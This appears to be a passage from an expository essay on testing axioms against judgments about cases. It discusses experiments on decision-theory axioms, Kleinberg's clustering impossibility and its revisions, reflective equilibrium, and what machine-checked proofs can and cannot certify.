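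In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives decision problems designed to test axioms like Savage's. He then showed them answers that other people had supposedly given, some consistent with the axioms and some not, and discussed the reasoning with them. Many of the executives had violated the axioms, but in discussion they tended to regard their violations as mistakes.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky suspected that the interviewer might have influenced participants in an earlier study. In 1974 they presented students with the Allais choices and similar ones about unknown probabilities. Students who violated Savage's principle then read a defence of it, while those who followed it read a defence of the violation, and all of them could choose again. Violations were no less common afterwards.

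Gilboa and colleagues note that economists tend to mistrust what people report about themselves when no choice depends on it. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck addressed this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) by giving participants a financial reason to state truthfully which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries. If a choice broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choice, give up the rule, or keep both. Many had selected the standard axioms, and many revised their choices to fit them.

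These results are compatible, because people may like a rule in the abstract and still be persuaded to break it in a particular case. Someone who has just endorsed a rule may also change a choice mainly to avoid looking inconsistent. A fair test should therefore make it as easy to give up the rule as to change the choice, and present the best argument for each.

Even a fair test supports only limited conclusions. If people revise their choices to fit the axiom, they treat it as a standard for decisions of that kind, which is good evidence for using it to advise them. They may not accept the same axiom for a government allocating kidneys. If a minority keeps its original choices, that does not show that the axiom is a bad standard for everyone else.

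A similar experiment could test consistency in clustering. Researchers could first ask people whether stronger evidence for a grouping should ever overturn it, then show them the houses before and after the move. The participants of interest would be those who answered "no" but then saw a hamlet. Ackerman and Ben-David give their readers an informal version of this test, using a picture of six clusters that a permitted change turns into three.

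### Weighing premises against consequences

Those participants would have to give up either the rule or their judgment about the houses. Nelson Goodman described in 1955 how we make such choices about rules of inference, and John Rawls later called the method reflective equilibrium. We compare general principles with our judgments about particular cases and revise whichever we trust less until they fit together.

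Because there is no definition of clustering for axioms to match, Ackerman and Ben-David propose a test of this kind, in which every clear example of clustering must satisfy all the axioms and every clear non-example must violate at least one. Kleinberg's axioms fail the first part, since each of them excludes some natural method. Ackerman and Ben-David's own three axioms failed the second part because they allowed a measure that doubles a partition's score whenever two particular items are in different clusters. They therefore added a fourth axiom, that the identity of the items must not affect the score.

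*Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) revises the principle so that the partition must stay the same only if the right number of clusters, as judged by a separate objective function, has not changed. If that number falls from three to two when the houses move, the revised axiom does not apply.

Peter Singer, Richard Brandt and others objected that in ethics this method protects prejudice by giving weight to judgments just because we already hold them. Brandt thought it did little more than reshuffle our prejudices. A slaveholder, for example, could presumably use it to find principles that fit his existing beliefs.

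Rawls answered by counting only considered judgments, which exclude those we make when we are upset or stand to gain. Norman Daniels added that the result must also fit background theories we accept for other reasons, such as theories about what people are like. This helps because prejudices often depend on false beliefs about people that evidence can correct, but a person's background theories may be biased in the same direction as their judgments. Trusting the axioms instead does not avoid the problem, because our sense that an axiom is obvious is also a judgment we already hold. The objection is a good reason not to treat an equilibrium as a proof, but a weaker reason to ignore what a principle implies about cases.

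### Formalizing the concept more than once

When only one person has translated a concept into symbols, it is hard to tell which features of the result come from the concept and which from the translation. In 1936 Alonzo Church defined computable functions using a symbolic calculus, and Alan Turing defined them using an imaginary machine. These very different definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions, which is one of the main reasons mathematicians trust them.

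Formalizations of clustering do not agree in this way. Kuroda and colleagues consider methods that return a hierarchy, in which smaller clusters sit inside larger ones. A hierarchy for the houses can contain both the three pairs and the group of four, so moving the last pair away does not force a choice between the two groupings. Richness here requires that, for every partition, some set of distances produces a hierarchy containing all of that partition's clusters. Consistency requires that those clusters remain in the hierarchy when the distances change in a way that favours the partition. Infinitely many methods satisfy richness, consistency, scale invariance and indifference to how we label the items.

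The short proof of Kleinberg's theorem relies on a conflict between putting everything in one cluster and leaving every item on its own. A hierarchy avoids this conflict because it always contains both the whole set and each single item. Changing the input does not remove the impossibility. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) considers networks in which only some pairs of items have a distance. The impossibility remains there until consistency is replaced, even if richness covers only partitions into connected clusters.

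The comparison therefore traces much of the conflict to the structural assumption that the method must return a single partition. Dropping that assumption doesn't help a shop that has to send each customer exactly one brochure, because the shop still needs a single partition.

Kuroda and colleagues also found that one version of single linkage satisfies their axioms, whereas similar versions of several other popular methods, including average linkage, do not. This could mean that the axioms are too strong or that these methods have a defect. Popularity alone is weak evidence for a method, so a better test is to check whether the methods give reasonable results on the data where they violate the axioms.

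Agreement between formalizations is good evidence only if they are independent. These researchers all started from Kleinberg's axioms and assumed that distances are the only relevant information. If that assumption is wrong, comparing their work will not reveal it.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and assumptions entered into it. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow 2009) formalizes two proofs of Arrow's theorem in this way and discusses gaps found in the literature. A checker is very good at exposing missing assumptions. It would have rejected the usual accounts of Cox's theorem at the step where they assume that an equation holds for all values.

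A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, distinguish "The rule must be Pareto-efficient" from "The outcome must be Pareto-optimal." Suppose a committee always chooses option A, whatever its members want. If they all like A best, the outcome is Pareto-optimal, but the rule is not Pareto-efficient because it would choose A even if everyone preferred B. In ordinary English, people might express either condition as "the decision should be efficient", but a checked theorem about one need not hold for the other.

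A proof checker can accept a theorem even when nothing satisfies the theorem's definition. Suppose someone defines a "good clustering function" as one that satisfies Kleinberg's three axioms. No such function exists, so they could prove that every good clustering function always returns exactly seven clusters, and a checker would accept the proof. Authors can guard against this by giving an example that satisfies their definition before they prove anything about it.

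Solvers have the same limitation. Geist and Endriss used one that records its inference steps, so that a separate program could verify every conflict they found with up to seven items. This check confirms that the clauses conflict, but it would not have revealed whether their own program had translated an axiom into the wrong clauses.

Mistranslation is common even where nobody disputes the concepts. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh re-examined a collection of competition problems used to test AI systems on formal proofs and found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements of more than half of them. They could correct these by reading the original problem. Fairness and consciousness have no original text, so people have to compare a formal statement with their judgments about cases, as they can with the houses on the road.
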